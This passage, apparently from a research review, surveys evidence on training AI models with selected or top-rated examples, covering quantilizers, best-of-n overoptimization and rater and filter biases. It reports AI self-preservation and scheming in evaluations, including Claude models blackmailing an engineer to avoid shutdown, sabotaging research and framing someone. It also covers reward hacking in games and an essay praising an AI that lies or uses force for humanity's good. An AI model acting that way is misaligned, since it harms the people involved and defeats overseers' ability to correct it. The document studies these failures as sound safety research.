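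Documents about badly behaved AI had a less consistent effect. When they were spread throughout training, they raised the base model's rate only to 50.8 percent on the article-based questions and made almost no difference on the textbook ones. After fine-tuning and preference optimization, that model's rate was 20.9 percent, which was better than the unfiltered model's. When the researchers added the documents only near the end of pretraining, the rate was about 42 percent after the same fine-tuning and preference optimization. The researchers have no clear explanation for this pattern.

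The test is also simple, since it only asks a model to pick the better of two printed options. A model that does this well might still behave badly during a long task. Choosing at random would give a rate of 50 percent, so the unfiltered model's 44.7 percent may partly reflect a small model that has not learned consistent standards for how an AI should act. The good examples also hardly changed the model's answers on a test of general personality traits such as agreeableness, and later training removed most of the differences in darker traits such as narcissism.

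The main limitation of this experiment as evidence about rated human behavior is that its documents describe AI behavior. It did not select the best-rated human behavior, and its filter removed discussion of AI in general, including favorable discussion. The experiment supports the broader idea that models learn behavior from examples, but a model may apply what it learns mainly to the kind of character the examples describe. Training on descriptions of admirable people could make it better at writing such characters without changing how it acts as an AI assistant.

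Two other results suggest that this distinction matters, because in both the model's behavior depended on who it was supposed to be. Tice and colleagues trained a model on stories about a virtuous character with a newly coined label. When they told the model that it was this character, it chose the misaligned action less often than the unfiltered model did. Kutasov and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude behaved worse in a test when the AI in the scenario had a different name.

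### Examples that give reasons

Kutasov and colleagues also tested most directly whether selecting good behavior is enough. Earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. The researchers generated thousands of similar temptations, let Claude respond, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it resisted. Training on these lowered the average rate of bad behavior only from 22 to 15 percent across three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime.

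They also tried training on only the transcripts that their reward model scored highest, and this worked even worse. The transcripts showed Claude's behavior rather than a person's, but the method was otherwise an ordinary case of training on the best-rated examples. The researchers think the reward model's scores were a poor measure of good conduct in these situations. If so, the problem was the ratings, and more accurate ones might have selected better examples.

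Changing the content of the examples helped much more. The researchers instructed Claude to think about ethics, honesty and its own uncertainty while it wrote the transcripts, then removed the instructions before training. Claude had resisted the temptation in the earlier transcripts too, but now it usually explained why the tempting action was wrong. Training on these transcripts lowered the rate to about 3 percent.

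The researchers got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which a user faces a moral dilemma and Claude gives advice. These conversations were less like the tests, so the result is better evidence that the lesson carried over to new situations. As a last step, Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written description of the values and character it wants Claude to have. Without that step, the rate was 19 percent.

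Stories also helped. Training on documents about the constitution together with fiction about admirable AI lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, and the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning for harmlessness. Tice and colleagues had found that stories about good AI, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, did much less than their other documents. They suggest this was because much of a story's text is plot and scenery, and because their other documents were closer to the test questions. Anthropic's stories described the characters' reasoning and feelings in detail, which may explain some of the difference, but Kutasov and colleagues are unsure which features of a story make it effective.

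These results support a modified form of the view. Good examples can improve a model's behavior a lot, but they work much better when they include good reasons for the behavior. Ordinary records of human behavior often leave those reasons out. A collection of excellent answers or polite refusals may contain very little moral reasoning, even if every item deserves its high rating.

Some evidence also suggests that good behavior carries over less reliably than supporters hope. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes experiments in which models of up to 110 billion parameters were trained on documents about desired behavior, after pretraining but before the later stages of training. In simple cases where the later training data fitted two possible motives, the documents could steer the model toward one of them. But when the researchers wanted a model to follow several rules,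 it robustly learned only the rules that some of the training data demonstrated. They conclude that there isn't enough public evidence to say the method can solve the central difficulties of aligning powerful AI.

### Self-interest in the best human examples

Another objection is that even the people who behave best have selfish tendencies. *A “Bitter Lesson” Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI* argues that evolution made people good at cooperating when everyone can gain, but generally selfish when one person's gain is another's loss and they won't deal with each other again. Societies control this selfishness with laws, police and economic incentives. A model that imitates people would learn the selfishness too.

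According to the essay, this is manageable while AI systems are about as capable as people, because the police could probably still stop one that broke the law. A far more capable system could outwit the police, the courts and the army. The essay compares such a system to an autocrat, since autocracies show how people tend to behave when nobody can restrain them. With few exceptions, the results have been terrible for almost everyone except the autocrat.

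Selecting the best-rated behavior would only partly solve this problem. A rater sees what someone did, usually in a situation where other people could notice and punish bad behavior. The rater can't tell whether the person would have acted the same way in secret, or with unlimited power. There are also few records of people who held enormous power and used it unselfishly, so the selected data would contain few such examples.

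However, the comparison with autocrats is weaker than it looks. Many autocrats fought hard for power, so their record is poor evidence of how the most conscientious people would use it. A model can also understand selfishness without acting selfishly. The essay accepts this second point and argues that an intelligent system could have almost any goal, including the well-being of all humanity. To give a system that goal, it proposes writing examples of ideal AI conduct instead of relying on human conduct.

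The simplest version would be a training set in which every character, human or not, cares above all about humanity's well-being. The essay rejects this version because a model trained that way would never have encountered a realistic human, and might misunderstand real people or try to change them.

The essay therefore proposes a training set in which people have their normal range of motives and AI systems always act well. Markers in the text would show when an AI is speaking or acting, and whenever a person behaved selfishly, an AI narrator would explain what was wrong. When the model is in use, software would let it write only as the AI, or as the AI quoting a person. The essay estimates that a model with human-level abilities might need up to a quadrillion tokens of such text, which would cost around $40 billion if other AI systems wrote it.

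Nobody has tested the full proposal. The documents that Tice and colleagues added are a small version of it without the markers, and the success of those documents makes the proposal more plausible. But Tice and colleagues measured a small model's choices between two options, while the essay is about systems that people might be unable to stop.

A commenter on the essay also argued that the people and programs writing the ideal examples would make systematic mistakes, and that the model would learn them. Having several copies of the model check one another wouldn't help much, because they would all share those mistakes. The author replied that every method based on human feedback has this problem, and that the first model only has to be good enough to help improve the next one. The commenter answered that an AI trained on flawed examples would be unusually bad at finding the flaws.

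### Who chooses the values

Anyone who writes or selects good examples has to decide what counts as good, and thoughtful people disagree. *A “Bitter Lesson” Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI* describes an ideal AI that would lie, steal or use force if this were best for humanity overall, and presents this as an advantage. Kutasov and colleagues' most effective instructions for generating examples told Claude to be deeply opposed to deception and to leave final decisions to people. Models trained on these two sets of examples would behave very differently in an emergency. Tice and colleagues call the choice of values an important open problem but do not study it.

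Solaiman and Dennison write that the power to decide what behavior is universally appropriate "cannot rest in any one entity." They also argue that avoiding the choice is impossible, because "lack of a position is still a position." They based their own positions largely on American and international human rights law, and they acknowledge that powerful institutions shape such standards.

Solaiman and Dennison respond by offering their method as a template that other groups can use with their own values. It uses eighty short texts, few enough for many organizations to write, and OpenAI let its customers choose the values for each application, within the limits of its charter. Solaiman and Dennison add that members of a community must help shape any position that affects it, especially if technology companies usually overlook them.

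This gives more people the power to choose, but it doesn't ensure that they will choose well. Solaiman and Dennison note that their method could probably make a model support nearly any position, so a group with cruel values could use it too. They also warn that setting positions for a large group risks marginalizing minorities within it. The approach works best when each community has its own version of the model. A chatbot that serves people in many countries still needs default positions on subjects where its users disagree, and Solaiman and Dennison say it is unclear who should decide them.

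## The view that imitating the top fraction of human behavior limits harm

Teaching good values requires some agreement on what good behavior is. The second view requires less agreement, because its supporters mainly want to prevent disasters. They expect a model that imitates capable people to avoid disasters, because people who do a job well rarely cause them.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formalized this idea in 2015 as the quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution of actions. MIRI's summary of the work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system tasked with making money on the stock market. If the system maximizes profit, it might crash the market, because its goal includes nothing about crashes.

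To build a quantilizer for this task, a designer could start with the trading plans people might write, each weighted by how likely a person is to write it. A program would then rank the plans by expected profit. With q at 0.01, the quantilizer draws a plan at random from the top 1 percent, in proportion to the plans' original probabilities. With q at 1 it imitates people, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer limited to plans people might write.

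### The limit on unmeasured harm

Write p(a) for the trusted probability of an action a, and c(a) for its cost, which can be any harm that the ranking leaves out. The cost can be zero but never negative. Since top-q selection makes no action more than 1/q times as common, each action's new probability is at most p(a)/q. Multiplying by the cost and adding up over all actions gives:

quantilizer's expected cost ≤ sum of (p(a)/q) × c(a) = (1/q) × expected cost of the trusted distribution

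This limit holds for every kind of harm, including harms nobody thought to measure. Suppose one in a million of the plans people write would cause a disaster. With q at 0.01, the quantilizer causes one at most 100 times as often, or one time in ten thousand. It reaches that limit only if all the disastrous plans rank in the top 1 percent. If the ranking has nothing to do with disasters, the chance stays at one in a million. The limit is useful only for rare harms. If 2 percent of ordinary plans were harmful, all of the quantilizer's plans could be harmful without exceeding it.

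A maximizer has no comparable limit on harm. If the plan with the highest reward is disastrous, the maximizer chooses it every time, no matter how rarely people chose it. Carey (2019) points out in *When to use quantilization* that the same is true of many agents that maximize a mixture of reward and similarity to people, because they also tend to settle on a single action.

A penalty on KL divergence doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a model chose the one-in-a-million disaster 1 percent of the time and otherwise behaved as before. Its KL divergence from the original would be only 0.08 nats, although the disaster would be 10,000 times as common. Keeping only the top 1 percent of behavior gives a divergence of 4.61 nats but makes the disaster at most 100 times as common. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* shows that penalizing the largest increase in any action's probability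 leads to a quantilizer instead.

Taylor also proved that no other method with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected score. If a method gives some action more than 1/q times its trusted probability, the limit fails whenever all the harm comes from that action. The best method therefore gives the top-ranked actions this maximum and all other actions zero probability.

### Goodhart's law

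The quantilizer is designed for cases where the ranking is only a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. A proxy tends to stop working once people optimize for it, which is known as Goodhart's law. Taylor (2016), in *Another view of quantilizers*, gives the example of a paperclip factory. Making more paperclips usually makes the factory more useful to its owner, but a factory that makes an extreme number is probably doing something its owner would hate. Taylor shows that a quantilizer gives the best guaranteed result if the proxy is accurate on average over ordinary actions but could be wrong in the worst possible way elsewhere.

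How badly a proxy fails depends on its largest errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment* that optimizing a proxy is more likely to backfire when the gap between the proxy and the goal has a long tail, meaning that very large errors are rare but not negligible.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) applies similar reasoning to questions with right and wrong answers. As n grows, best-of-n increasingly depends on whether the highest scores belong to correct or incorrect answers. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and the scores of correct and incorrect answers each follow a bell curve. The correct answers average 1 with a standard deviation of 1. The incorrect ones average 0 but have a standard deviation of 2.

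| Answers kept | Share correct |
| --- | --- |
| All | 50% |
| Score above 1 | 62% |
| Score above 2 | 50% |
| Score above 3 | 25% |
| Score above 4 | 6% |

In this example, the reward model scores correct answers higher than wrong ones on average, so moderate selection improves the results. But strong selection mostly picks wrong answers that happen to receive very high scores.

### What happens to best-of-n as n grows

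Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured this effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model as the "gold standard" instead. They trained a second reward model, the proxy, on its judgments and optimized answers for the proxy's score. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score at first rose like the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, then declined, which is called overoptimization. Larger language models gave better answers overall, but the gap between their proxy and gold scores was about the same as for smaller ones.

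The decline can start early. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a 2023 experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which best-of-n got worse once n went above 16. The experiment had noise in 25 percent of the preference labels, about the level of disagreement in real human ratings.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-part bound on how far best-of-n can fall short of a good comparison model. The first part shrinks in proportion to 1/n, because more draws are more likely to include a good answer. The second grows in proportion to √n × ε, where ε is the reward model's typical error on the original model's answers. Going from 10 draws to 40 cuts the first part to a quarter and doubles the second.

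The second part follows from the same reasoning as the quantilizer's limit. Best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as common, so it can make the average squared error at most n times as large and the typical error at most √n times as large. Huang and colleagues prove that in the worst cases the losses grow at about this rate. In a test on school math problems, accuracy first rose with n and then fell, even as the reward model's scores went up.

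They also designed an alternative to best-of-n that limits how much more common any answer can become, with a setting separate from the number of draws. Drawing more answers then takes more computation but can't push performance below a guaranteed level. In best-of-n, the number of draws also sets the limit, and a developer may have no way to know in advance how many draws it will take for performance to start declining on a given prompt.

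More recent theory is more favorable to best-of-n. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure success by win rate, the share of comparisons in which the chosen answer beats one from the original model. By this measure, no method beats best-of-n with a well-chosen n, though too large an n still causes overoptimization. A reward model that ranked every answer correctly would remove this problem, since *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that such a model is always optimal for best-of-n.

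### Building an approximate quantilizer

Best-of-n with a fixed, moderate n is close to a quantilizer. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) suggests asking a language model how a good person would do a task, drawing 1/q answers and returning the best one. With 100 draws, a one-in-a-million disaster has at most a one in ten thousand chance of being among the answers, and so at most that chance of being chosen. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has the same limit, although best-of-n favors the very highest scores more. A developer who wanted a closer match could draw 10,000 answers, keep the top 100 and pick one at random.

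Rejection sampling can match a quantilizer exactly. If the developer knows the score that only the top 1 percent of answers reach, the program can draw answers until one reaches that score, which takes 100 draws on average. Fine-tuning a model on the selected answers avoids repeating these draws for every request. Top-q selection from human examples applies the same filter to behavior that people have already produced, so a model that fitted the selected examples perfectly would be a quantilizer over human behavior.

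The limit doesn't cover a real model's mistakes in fitting the slice, such as actions that no person in the sample took.

### Choosing how much to keep

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, treats true performance as the rating plus a part that the rating misses. Suppose the missed part is never positive and averages -k across people's actions. Then a quantilizer that imitates the top-rated fraction q of those actions has an average true performance of at least their average rating minus k/q. The table below assumes that ratings follow a bell curve and that k is 0.02 standard deviations.

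| Fraction kept (q) | Average rating | Largest possible hidden loss | Guaranteed performance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| 0.1 | 1.76 | 0.2 | 1.56 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 20 | −16.6 |

As training keeps a smaller fraction of top-rated behavior, the average rating rises slowly, while the possible hidden loss rises tenfold each time the fraction is cut tenfold. A cautious designer should therefore stop well before keeping only the very best-rated examples, even when the hidden losses from people's behavior are small.

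Carey tested the idea on recordings of people playing three games, each with a misleading reward. In one, the designer wanted a simulated hopping robot to move forward and stay up, but the reward measured only how far the robot leaned forward. In another, a pinball player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers indefinitely, which the designer didn't want.

In all three games, agents trained to maximize the misleading reward scored high on it but performed badly by the true measure. The quantilizers beat those agents in every game. Keeping the top 1 percent of recordings clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping game, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. Pinball was the only game in which the theory gave any guarantee, so the experiments support the warning against maximizing better than they support imitating only the top fraction of behavior.

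### Power and danger rise together

Jermyn argues that a quantilizer offers little advantage over the model it samples from, because the arithmetic that limits its harm also limits its benefits. If one research plan in a million would lead to a cure for a disease, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 picks such a plan at most once in ten thousand tries. Lowering q makes a cure more likely, but it also allows more disasters. With a language model, strong selection might even favor answers written in the character of a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant scientist.

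A commenter replied that quantilizers were meant to be safer than maximizers, not safer than imitation. The two limits also differ because the designer chooses a ranking that favors useful plans. Selection should therefore push benefits toward their limit, but it pushes harm toward its limit only if the ranking also favors dangerous plans. That is a real possibility for powerful plans, but much less likely for a task like answering a customer's question.

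### Long chains of choices

The limit applies to each random draw, and a long task may involve thousands of draws. Suppose a model writes a 30-token sentence and picks every token from the best-rated half of its options. This can double each token's probability, so the whole sentence can become 2³⁰, or about a billion, times as likely as before. Picking the whole sentence from the best-rated half of possible sentences would at most double its probability.

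If each choice caused its own separate harm, the total would still at most double. The danger is harm that only a particular combination of choices causes, such as 30 tokens that look harmless individually but together form a destructive command. Taylor recognized that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. The natural remedy is to rate and select whole plans, but this is harder because good whole plans are rarer than good single steps. It also means giving up methods that work well in practice. The T-shirt robot improved because its developers selected one-second pieces of demonstrations, but selection at that scale guarantees almost nothing about a whole minute of folding.

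### Whether ordinary behavior is safe to copy

A one-in-a-million risk of disaster is tolerable in one person's decision, but a model that handles a million requests a day would cause one disaster a day on average by imitating people faithfully, and up to 100 a day with q at 0.01. Developers would need a much safer starting distribution than ordinary human behavior, and unscreened web text is a poor candidate. Even Jermyn's prompt about a good person might lead the model to imitate someone who only believes they are good. The commenter who defended quantilizers considered an unsafe starting distribution a more serious problem than the statistical trade-off.

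Human behavior can also look safer than it is if hidden benefits cancel out hidden harms. Suppose 99 of every 100 ordinary actions each do 1 unit of unmeasured harm, while the hundredth does 99 units of unmeasured good. The average is zero, but if selection drops the hundredth action, only harm is left. This is why Carey's guarantee requires a limit on hidden benefits. Without limits on hidden benefits or hidden losses, only plain imitation keeps any guarantee. In *When to use quantilization*, Carey considers this the realistic case for fully general, autonomous AI, because its actions could have enormous effects in either direction. It is not yet known whether narrower tasks meet the conditions.

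### Tasks beyond human reach

Some people want AI to do things no person has done, such as curing a disease that no researcher has been able to cure. People would almost never take the actions this requires, so a rule that keeps the model close to human behavior also prevents it from finding the cure. Carey concludes that imitation can produce systems that think faster than people but not better.

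A commenter on Jermyn's essay suggested repeatedly training a model on its own successful outputs, so that its standard for good research gradually rises. Jermyn still worried that a series of small improvements could lead from an average human to a dangerous AI. Each round would also start from a distribution further from the one people trusted. The quantilizer therefore suits work that capable people already do well, which includes much of what people now ask AI models to do.

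### Dropping the extreme top

If the worst failures have the highest ratings, a designer could discard the top-rated actions as well. In a 2023 question listed in *Quantilization*, LessWrong's index of forum posts on the subject, Alex Altair asked why quantilizers don't already do this. They don't because Taylor's proof assumes nothing about where in the ranking the harm is. If it could be anywhere, discarding the top gives up good ratings and spreads the probability over fewer actions.

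Dropping the highest-rated examples sacrifices little, however. Suppose a developer keeps examples between the 90th and 99th percentiles instead of the whole top tenth. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average falls only from 1.76 to 1.65 standard deviations above the mean, and the limit on harm rises from 10 times the human level to 11. The benefit can be larger. In the earlier example with two bell curves, 62 percent of the answers that scored above 1 were correct. Dropping those that scored above 2 raises this to 69 percent.

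The right cutoff for excluding top-rated examples depends on how the proxy's errors grow with the rating, and a small mistake about this can put the cutoff in the wrong place. If the top examples earned their ratings by being excellent, the developer throws away the best material. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* offers a way to estimate, from the reward scores alone, the risk of drawing too many answers, but the method needs further work for cases where wrong answers score higher on average. A simpler check for human examples is to have people compare a sample from the top 1 percent with a sample from just below it.

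## The view that selection passes on the raters' tastes

Even a check like that depends on who makes the comparison. People who hold the third view think this is true of all selection. In their view, examples are always best by someone's standard, and a model trained on them learns that standard along with the skill. They worry that the model will learn a preference for familiar phrasing, or for the subjects that educated city people write about, as if it were quality in general. They can worry about this without thinking that raters are careless or malicious.

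### Which writing a quality filter keeps

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, tested this on the filter OpenAI used for GPT-3. They rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's description, with books, Wikipedia and web pages popular on Reddit as the good examples. They then used it to score 910,000 articles from student newspapers at 1,410 American high schools. Schools all over the country have such newspapers, and census data describe the area around each school.

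Newspapers from larger schools and from schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher, but each effect was small. With the other factors held constant, a newspaper's average score was about 1 point out of 100 higher where the share of local adults with a college degree was 17 percentage points higher, or where home values were twice as high. All the factors together explained only 14 percent of the variation between schools.

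Subject and style mattered more. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than those about food. Doubling a piece's length raised its score by 9 points, and using "I" or "you" lowered it by 5. The main comparison of schools didn't adjust for subject, so part of the gap between rich and poor areas may come from what the students chose to write about.

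A developer might want more training text about elections than about food, but the filter also failed to track several other kinds of quality. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets got about the same scores. In 12,100 essays from an English exam, the filter's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks and depended far more on the exam question. Answers about whether advertisements exaggerate scored much higher than answers about whether to travel in a group, which tended to include personal experiences. Poetry and plays that had won a Pulitzer Prize scored lower than winning nonfiction and novels, and lower even than fan fiction.

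The correlation between a newspaper's average score and local education was 0.30. With that correlation, the earlier formula predicts that keeping the top tenth would raise average education by about half a standard deviation. The real shift would be smaller, because articles within one newspaper also differ, which weakens the correlation for single articles.

Newer filters use other reference texts, but Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, found a similar pattern in 13 of the 16 they tested. African American Language is a variety of English that many African Americans use, with its own consistent grammar. For example, "he be driving" describes a habit. The researchers took equal numbers of web documents that a classifier had labeled as this variety or as the mainstream English associated with white Americans, and the 13 filters were more likely to remove the African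 American Language. Wikipedia is mostly in mainstream English, yet two of the three exceptions had it among their reference texts, so a filter's effect on a dialect is hard to guess from the texts it uses.

In a web collection with little filtering, 0.18 percent of documents were in African American Language. In FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only highly educational pages, the share was 0.0009 percent, or 200 times lower.

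These figures are uncertain because the classifier made many mistakes. Three native speakers checked its labels on documents from another collection. Among documents labeled with at least 80 percent confidence, they found recognizable features of the dialect in less than a third. Many of the others were lists of search terms or musicians' names. The test of the 16 filters used documents with the same level of confidence, so the filters may have rejected some of them for being lists. The documents labeled as African American Language were also shorter on average, which could lower their scores.

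Deas and colleagues also ran the filters on song lyrics, tweets and transcripts of real conversations by speakers of the dialect. Most filters were more likely to keep the transcripts than the lyrics or tweets. Few such transcripts are online, so the researchers suggest that the choice of sources may affect a dialect's share of the training data more than the filter does.

### Why raters reward familiar text

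People who compare chatbot answers may have a simpler bias. Psychologists have long found that people like things they have seen before, and that text which is easy to process seems truer and better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call the resulting tendency typicality bias: when two answers are equally correct, raters give the more familiar-sounding one a higher score. They write the reward for an answer as:

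reward = true quality + α × log-likelihood of the text

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that a base model assigns to the text. It is a proxy for familiarity, because a base model has learned which text is common. Raters reward only true quality if α is zero, and also reward predictability if α is positive.

To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset whose raters scored each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores and tested whether the more predictable answer got the higher helpfulness score. α was 0.57 when they measured predictability with one base model and 0.65 with another. Each standard deviation of difference in predictability raised the odds that raters would find the more predictable answer more helpful by 42 to 47 percent. In four other preference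 datasets, the preferred answer was the more predictable one 52 to 62 percent of the time. GPT-4 rated the answers in one of these datasets, so the pattern isn't limited to human raters.

As explained earlier, preference training ideally multiplies each answer's original probability p(x) by exp(reward/β). Putting in the reward above gives:

p(x) × exp((true quality + α × log p(x)) / β) = p(x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

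The typicality term becomes an extra power of p(x). Suppose a base model produces three equally good jokes with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and squaring and rescaling the probabilities gives 78, 20 and 2 percent. Larger exponents push the most common joke toward 100 percent. No rater thought that joke was better than the others, but a slight preference for the familiar was enough to make the model favor it. Better optimization wouldn't correct this, because the bias is in the ratings.

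The size of the exponent in practice is much less certain than its direction. The HelpSteer test used the average log-likelihood per token, while the derivation uses the total for the whole answer. For a 100-token answer, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of 0.0057 on the total. With β at 0.1, the exponent would then be about 1.06, rather than the 6.7 you get by putting 0.57 straight into the formula. If one of two equally good 100-token answers is more predictable by 0.3 nats per token, even the smaller exponent would make it about 5.5 times as common relative to the other as it was before.

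Log-likelihood also measures more than familiarity. Clear, grammatical and coherent text is easier to predict, so raters who liked clarity would produce a positive α too, and two equally correct answers can differ in clarity. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, had trouble separating familiarity from clarity when they tried to make a model write stories that were less predictable but just as good. Making the model's word choice more random lowered predictability in 19 of 20 pairs. But when the researchers read four of the pairs without knowing which story was which, they gave every ordinary story 5 out of 5 for coherence and the altered ones 2, 3, 4 and 4. One altered story described a river as shown on a map and then as missing from it. Some of the measured typicality bias is therefore probably a reasonable preference for text that makes sense. A stronger test would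 match answers on clarity as well as correctness.

### Ratings that record no settled preference

Talk of raters' tastes assumes that raters have tastes to pass on. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings don't reflect any stable preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that the same person may answer differently a few months later. The paper distinguishes four kinds of rating:

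- a non-attitude, where the rater has no preference and answers because the task requires it
- a constructed preference, which the rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out
- a measurement artifact, such as a misread question
- a genuine preference, which stays fairly stable over time and across wordings

The researchers looked for pairs of very similar items rated by the same person. In PRISM, a collection of chatbot conversations that users scored out of 100, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20 percent of these pairs. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful requests were, the figure was 36 percent. One person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a polite greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100, the maximum harm score, and a differently worded request for much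 the same thing at 0.

In PRISM, 44 of the inconsistencies involved exactly the same exchange. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view. All 44 were already inconsistent, so these proportions don't apply to ratings in general. When PluriHarms raters saw two requests with the same meaning, 71 percent of their scores were within 15 points of each other.

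The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores that were 13 points lower on average than the other half's. This difference doesn't average out over many raters, as random inconsistency would. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of requests. Inattention doesn't seem to explain all of this, since people who had passed attention checks were still inconsistent.

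The consistent raters weren't necessarily right. Someone who marks nearly everything as extremely harmful will look very consistent because their scores barely vary. Dropping inconsistent raters could therefore make the standard stricter while appearing only to remove noise. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether such filtering produces better reward models.

### Whose opinions tuned models match

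If models learn raters' tastes, their opinions might come to resemble those of the raters. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models' answers to 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls with the answers of 60 groups of people. The base models were closest to moderates and people with lower incomes. The OpenAI models with further training were relatively closer to liberal, well-educated and well-paid people.

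The scores for two OpenAI models, where 1 is a perfect match, show that this shift was only relative:

| Group | Base model (davinci) | Tuned model (text-davinci-003) | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |

The tuned model matched each of these groups less well than the base model did, but the match with liberals and richer people fell less. It typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single option, while real groups are divided. On contentious topics, its answers came close to the most common answer among liberals and moderates.

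The tuned models best matched groups that resemble the workers who rated answers for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model. Those workers were mostly young and college-educated. Santurkar and colleagues warn against concluding that the raters caused the shift, because OpenAI hasn't published who rated answers for the models it released. A tuned model from AI21 Labs showed no such shift.

Later evidence also suggests that the bias doesn't run in a single political direction. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) put similar questions to seven open reward models and treated the reward for each option as a measure of the model's support for it. The models were similar in which groups they matched best and worst, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They best matched people from the American South with less formal education, possibly because a reward model that hardly distinguishes between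 the options will look closest to whichever group is most evenly divided. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) examined 27 reward models and preference-trained models and concluded that a higher score on the standard benchmark doesn't always mean less social bias, so choosing a reward model for its general accuracy may not remove such biases.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence about cause. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used poll questions on which most Democrats disagreed with most Republicans, and similar questions that divided people by education or religion. For each division, they built eleven training sets, with one group's answers making up from 0 to 100 percent of the examples. They trained three base models on these sets, either by imitation alone or by imitation followed by other methods.

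On subjects covered in training, the models exaggerated the imbalance in the training answers. If 70 percent of those answers were Democratic, a model would typically side with Democrats more than 70 percent of the time. The models also leaned the same way on other subjects, though less strongly. Letting them reason before answering removed most of the exaggeration but not the lean. A modest majority among raters could therefore affect the model more than its size suggests, at least when the ratings depend on the opinions an answer expresses.

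Tuned models still hold a good deal of information about what other people think. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) found in *Emulate or Estimate?* that tuned models were generally better than base models at estimating how a group would answer a poll question. But when the models played members of different groups, their answers put the groups about twice as far apart as they really are. Training seems to have changed the opinions the models express more than the information they hold about other people's opinions.

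### When models do the rating

Developers now often use a model as the rater, which raises the worry that training could narrow a model's taste as well as its writing. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this on two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. At each stage of training, from the base model onward, models in each family wrote short stories and judged pairs of stories by the other family.

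The models' stories became more predictable. Measured with a base model from the other family, the trained models' stories were 7 to 9 percent less surprising per token for OLMo-2 and 24 to 25 percent less for Zephyr. The models' taste as judges hardly changed. When asked which story was better, no trained model's preference for the more predictable one grew by as much as one percentage point on the best estimate, though growth of about 5 points is still possible for the pairs that differed most in predictability.

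Training did make the judges' answers depend more on the length and order of the two stories when they were asked which was more creative. In 87 percent of comparisons, one trained Zephyr judge also chose a story with its words in random order over the original, perhaps because it took "creative" to mean "unusual." The study used only ten writing prompts and models with about 7 billion parameters, so stronger judges may behave differently.

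The judges saw only the other family's stories, so the experiment couldn't show whether models favor their own writing. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports no detectable self-preference beyond a general liking for model-written text. It describes the self-preference found in earlier work as real but small, uneven and mostly due to style. In some of that work, rewriting both answers in the same style reduced the effect by a third to a half. Where answers can be checked, strong judges often prefer their own because those answers are correct.

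A shared taste is in some ways harder to deal with than self-preference. A developer could avoid self-preference by using another company's model as the judge, but this wouldn't help if both models rate the same style highly. Leanings can also spread without any rating. When Liu and colleagues trained smaller models on the output of models with a political lean, the smaller models picked up the lean even though the training text contained no explicit opinion questions.

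### Choosing a standard openly

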